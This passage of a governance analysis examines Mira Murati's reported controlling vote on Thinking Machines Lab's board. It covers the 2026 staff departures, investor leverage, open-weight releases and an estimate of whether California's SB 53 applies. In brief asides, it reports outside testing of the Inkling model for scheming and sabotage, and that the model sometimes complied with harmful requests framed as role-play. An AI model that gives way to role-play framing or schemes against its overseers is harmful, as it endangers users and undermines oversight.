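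OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Nobody outside the board had the votes to overrule the four directors. They gave way because the staff and the largest investor wanted Altman back, and the directors could not run the company without its staff.

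## The arguments for and against one person controlling the board

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman had enough votes to do so but lacked the staff's support. Under the reported terms, Murati, who was their interim chief executive for a weekend, could always outvote the rest of the board at her own company. She does not appear to have explained publicly why she wanted this power, so the case for it rests on what outside investors have inferred about her motives and those of her backers.

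### The case for a secure founder vote

The argument for founder control is that it can protect a company's mission from its investors. Investors gain board seats in each funding round, and after several rounds their directors can outnumber everyone else. Venture funds have to return money to their own backers, so a board they control may sell the company or drop a mission that pays too slowly. A founder who can outvote the other directors can refuse. If the mission is worth more to the public than the sale, the public gains from the refusal.

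Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that the reported vote solves this problem because it prevents an "investor-controlled board" no matter how many seats investors get. He called it "a governance innovation" and thought Murati could ask for it because of her record, her team and the size of the opportunity in AI.

Investors do not always end up with a majority, since founders negotiate over seats in every round, but the risk is real enough to justify some protection. However, Murati would need only a veto, not the "plus one," to refuse a sale or a change of mission. The extra vote also lets her sell a division or release a model when every other director objects, a power that fear of investors does not justify.

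One argument for Murati's extra votes is that they prevent deadlock. If she and the other directors could only block each other, the company might be unable to raise money or replace an executive. Narrower terms could also prevent deadlock, such as letting an independent director break ties or having Murati's extra votes expire after a few years.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures suggested why investors might accept such terms. He reasoned that a company like Microsoft would pay one or two billion dollars to hire Murati and her team. Investors usually have a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary stockholders receive anything, so they could expect to recover their investment even if the company failed. In Butler's view, they were buying an option on "the next Meta, the next Google."

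That floor depends on a sale that Murati could block. Protective provisions would not help, because they let investors stop a sale but not force one. The floor also depends on the team staying together, since a rival can hire the researchers one by one and pay the investors nothing.

Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings pointed out that these terms sometimes just put in writing the control a founder already has. This was probably true of Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, when it had no product and investors were paying for Murati and the people she had recruited. But a written right can outlast the conditions that made it reasonable. If researchers left or products failed, Murati would have less practical influence over the company, and her formal control would matter more. Stevens placed the arrangement at "one end of a very wide spectrum" and thought the right amount of founder control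 depended on the case.

### The case against

Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who wins every vote "invalidates the core function of the board," which is to govern major corporate decisions. The other directors would no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. He expected the structure to stay rare because most investors would refuse it.

The other directors could still question Murati, read the company's records and raise concerns before a decision. But because they could not outvote her, they would have less reason to prepare a difficult case, and she would have less reason to answer it.

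The objection is strongest when the board has to judge Murati. Boards dismiss chief executives who perform badly, conceal information or become unfit for the job. Under the reported terms, Murati would cast the deciding votes on her own dismissal. Stockholders might be able to remove her as a director, depending on the charter and who holds the founders' shares, but they usually know less about the company than its board.

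The company would also depend heavily on one person's judgment. Murati's extra votes change a result only when most of the other directors disagree with her, so their value depends on how often she is right in those cases. A good general record does not show that. If investors' directors wanted faster revenue and she resisted, she might well be defending the mission. If independent directors with safety expertise all thought a model was dangerous and she did not, their agreement would be a reason to think she was wrong. Because the other directors' names are not public, outsiders cannot tell which kind of disagreement is more likely.

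### Murati's own remarks on governance

In a June 2026 interview, Emily Chang asked Murati whether people should trust the current leaders of AI, including Altman. Murati replied that ideally governance and decision making "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. She added that even well-intentioned people make mistakes and can misjudge the consequences of a decision.

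Taken at face value, this is an argument against the vote Murati reportedly has. The page for *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* lists twelve of Chang's questions, and none is about that vote. But the list leaves out some questions, including the one about trusting Altman.

A more charitable reading is that Murati was thinking about power across the industry and wanted the public to provide the checks. She said people should have the tools and information to judge AI for themselves, instead of relying on an authority's "stamp of approval." She gave the need to share knowledge and tools as part of the reason for her lab's more open approach.

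In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download its learned parameters and run or modify it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise a developer's choices, and that without strong open models expertise could become concentrated in a few labs. On this view, Murati's control of one company could help spread power across the industry, because she could stop a larger rival from buying it and closing its models.

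This makes her position more coherent, but outsiders can study a model only once they have it, and they have no say in whether the company releases it. Murati could also use her majority to end the open approach. Her point about well-intentioned people making mistakes applies to her too, and openness doesn't give anyone inside the company the power to correct her.

### Four situations that would test the vote

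Murati's reported voting control could let her delay a risky model even if the investors' directors wanted to release it. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab announced a new model on November 5 but said it would withhold the weights until outside safety testing was complete, which it expected the following week. A day later, Business Insider reported that the company was negotiating a $5 billion funding round, according to 孙's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). If the testers had found a serious problem, a long delay could have hurt those talks. An ordinary board could have ordered the release or replaced the chief executive, but Murati's reported control would have let her hold the model back for as long as the company's money lasted.

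If the directors wanted the delay and Murati refused, she would win just as easily. If the release then proved to be a mistake, the company could not undo it, because it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous chemical, biological and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Outside testers can warn the company, but no report suggests that they can block a release the way OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

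The stakes of such a dispute still seem limited. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) places Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" in tests related to loss of control. The company also concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models, although the model sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play. This is the developer's own conclusion, but outside testing informed it. The stakes would be higher with a much more capable model, and Murati would still control the board.

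Murati's vote therefore protects her decisions whether they are cautious or reckless. It makes the company safer only if she is more cautious than the directors she overrules, or better at judging the risk.

If someone offered to buy the company, Murati could reject the offer without putting it to the stockholders. That would protect the mission if the buyer planned to close the company's models or abandon its work on human collaboration. But she could also reject a good offer because she preferred to stay in charge, and investors and employees would bear much of the cost. If she wanted to sell and the other directors did not, she could outvote them, but she would still need the stockholders' approval, and investors might be able to block the sale under their protective provisions.

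The arrangement is least predictable if Murati dies or leaves. If the extra votes belong to her by name, they would disappear, and investors might gain control of the board. If they belong to the seat, her successor would inherit them, so whoever had the right to appoint that successor would in effect choose who controlled the board. The successor might not share her views on safety or openness. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, choose their own successors, so the Trust does not depend on any one of them.

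A serious illness could be worse than Murati's departure. If she were too ill to attend but remained a director, the board would lack a quorum and could not act, unless the bylaws had lowered the quorum requirement.

### Whether staff can act as a check

A majority on the board does not stop employees from leaving. On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. About an hour later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, fellow co-founder Luke Metz, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team.

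The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's dismissal. Murati told staff that the company had fired him for "unethical conduct," according to a person who spoke to The Information. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which also relies on The Information, reports that she cited poor performance and talking to competitors. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct, and said publicly that the hires had been in the works for several weeks. Kahn and Goldman asked Zoph and both companies for comment but got no on-the-record response.

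The accounts agree that Zoph was in contact with a competitor before he lost his job, but not on whether he did anything wrong. The public evidence does not settle that question.

Metz and Schoenholz resigned on Slack while Murati was still telling employees about Zoph, which reportedly surprised her. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving by Thursday. Four of the five people who left that week went to OpenAI. Meta had already hired another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, and by June five founding members had gone there, according to The Next Web.

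Murati's control of the board could help her dismiss an executive but not keep his colleagues from leaving. The departures also weakened Butler's floor, because OpenAI hired several of the people a buyer would have paid for, without buying the company.

The departures are weaker evidence that staff can restrain Murati's decisions. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at the company told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, although unclear product plans had also frustrated some employees. Kahn and Goldman thought limited access to computing power might have contributed too. Murati told Chang that building an AI lab so quickly compresses years of normal turnover into months, and that pay is rarely the only reason people leave. None of these explanations involves a protest over safety or her voting power.

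Staff could still act as a check if enough of them jointly opposed a decision, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. But they would need to do so before the decision took effect. Resignations after a release would hurt the company without undoing the release. The people most worried about safety might also be the first to leave, which would mean fewer critics inside.

### What new investors could demand

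Several investors told The Information that Zoph's departure had come as a complete surprise. If Murati did not have to consult them about her chief technology officer, their most practical influence is over the next funding round. They could refuse to invest unless she gave up the extra vote, accepted an expiry date for it or agreed that certain decisions needed other directors' support. Murati's vote would decide whether the board approved such a change to the charter, but she would have a strong reason to support it if the company needed the money.

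Her bargaining position in late 2026 was better than the January departures might suggest. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on an index of model capabilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 13 for the earlier Inkling-Small. According to 孙, it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the company released the weights. The best open-weight model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Investors who expect this progress to continue may accept terms they would otherwise reject.

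If Nvidia supplies about half of the money, as Dina reported from the September talks, it could have considerable influence even without a board seat, because Thinking Machines also depends on its chips. But investors negotiate mainly to protect their investment. They might ask for a say over a sale and leave Murati free to decide how much safety testing a model needs, or they might use their influence to speed up a release. Their bargaining power is also greatest before they pay, and after a $5 billion round Murati might not need more money from them for some time.

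### Whether California's SB 53 applies

Regulation could limit Murati's choices regardless of what her investors accept. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Thinking Machines Lab has not published Inkling's training compute, but it has disclosed enough to estimate the compute for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

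A standard approximation multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, the small pieces of data a model learns from. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process each token. Thinking Machines Lab puts Inkling's at 41 billion, out of 975 billion in total, and its pretraining data at 45 trillion tokens:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

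This is about one-ninth of the threshold. The law also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. To reach the threshold, Inkling's later training would have had to use about eight times as much compute as its pretraining, which seems unlikely.

The company's later models are probably below the threshold too:

- Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). If it trained on as much data as Inkling, its pretraining took about 3.2 × 10^24 operations.
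- Inkling 2 Small has 17 billion. Pretraining alone would reach the threshold only with about 980 trillion tokens, nearly 22 times Inkling's total. The company also describes a "large" reinforcement learning run but does not give its compute.
- Inkling 2 Mini has only 3 billion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). It passes data through some of its layers three times, which adds compute, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

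On these estimates, Thinking Machines Lab has probably not yet released a model that would bring it under SB 53. A larger model could bring it under the law as soon as training began, even if the company had not announced the model. The planned gigawatt of Nvidia systems would make such a model easier to train.

If the law did apply, the company would have to publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It could not retaliate against employees who reported a catastrophic danger, so staff who disagreed with Murati would have a protected way to alert the authorities. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. SB 53 does not require state approval before a release, so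 Murati could still go ahead with one over the objections of every other director.
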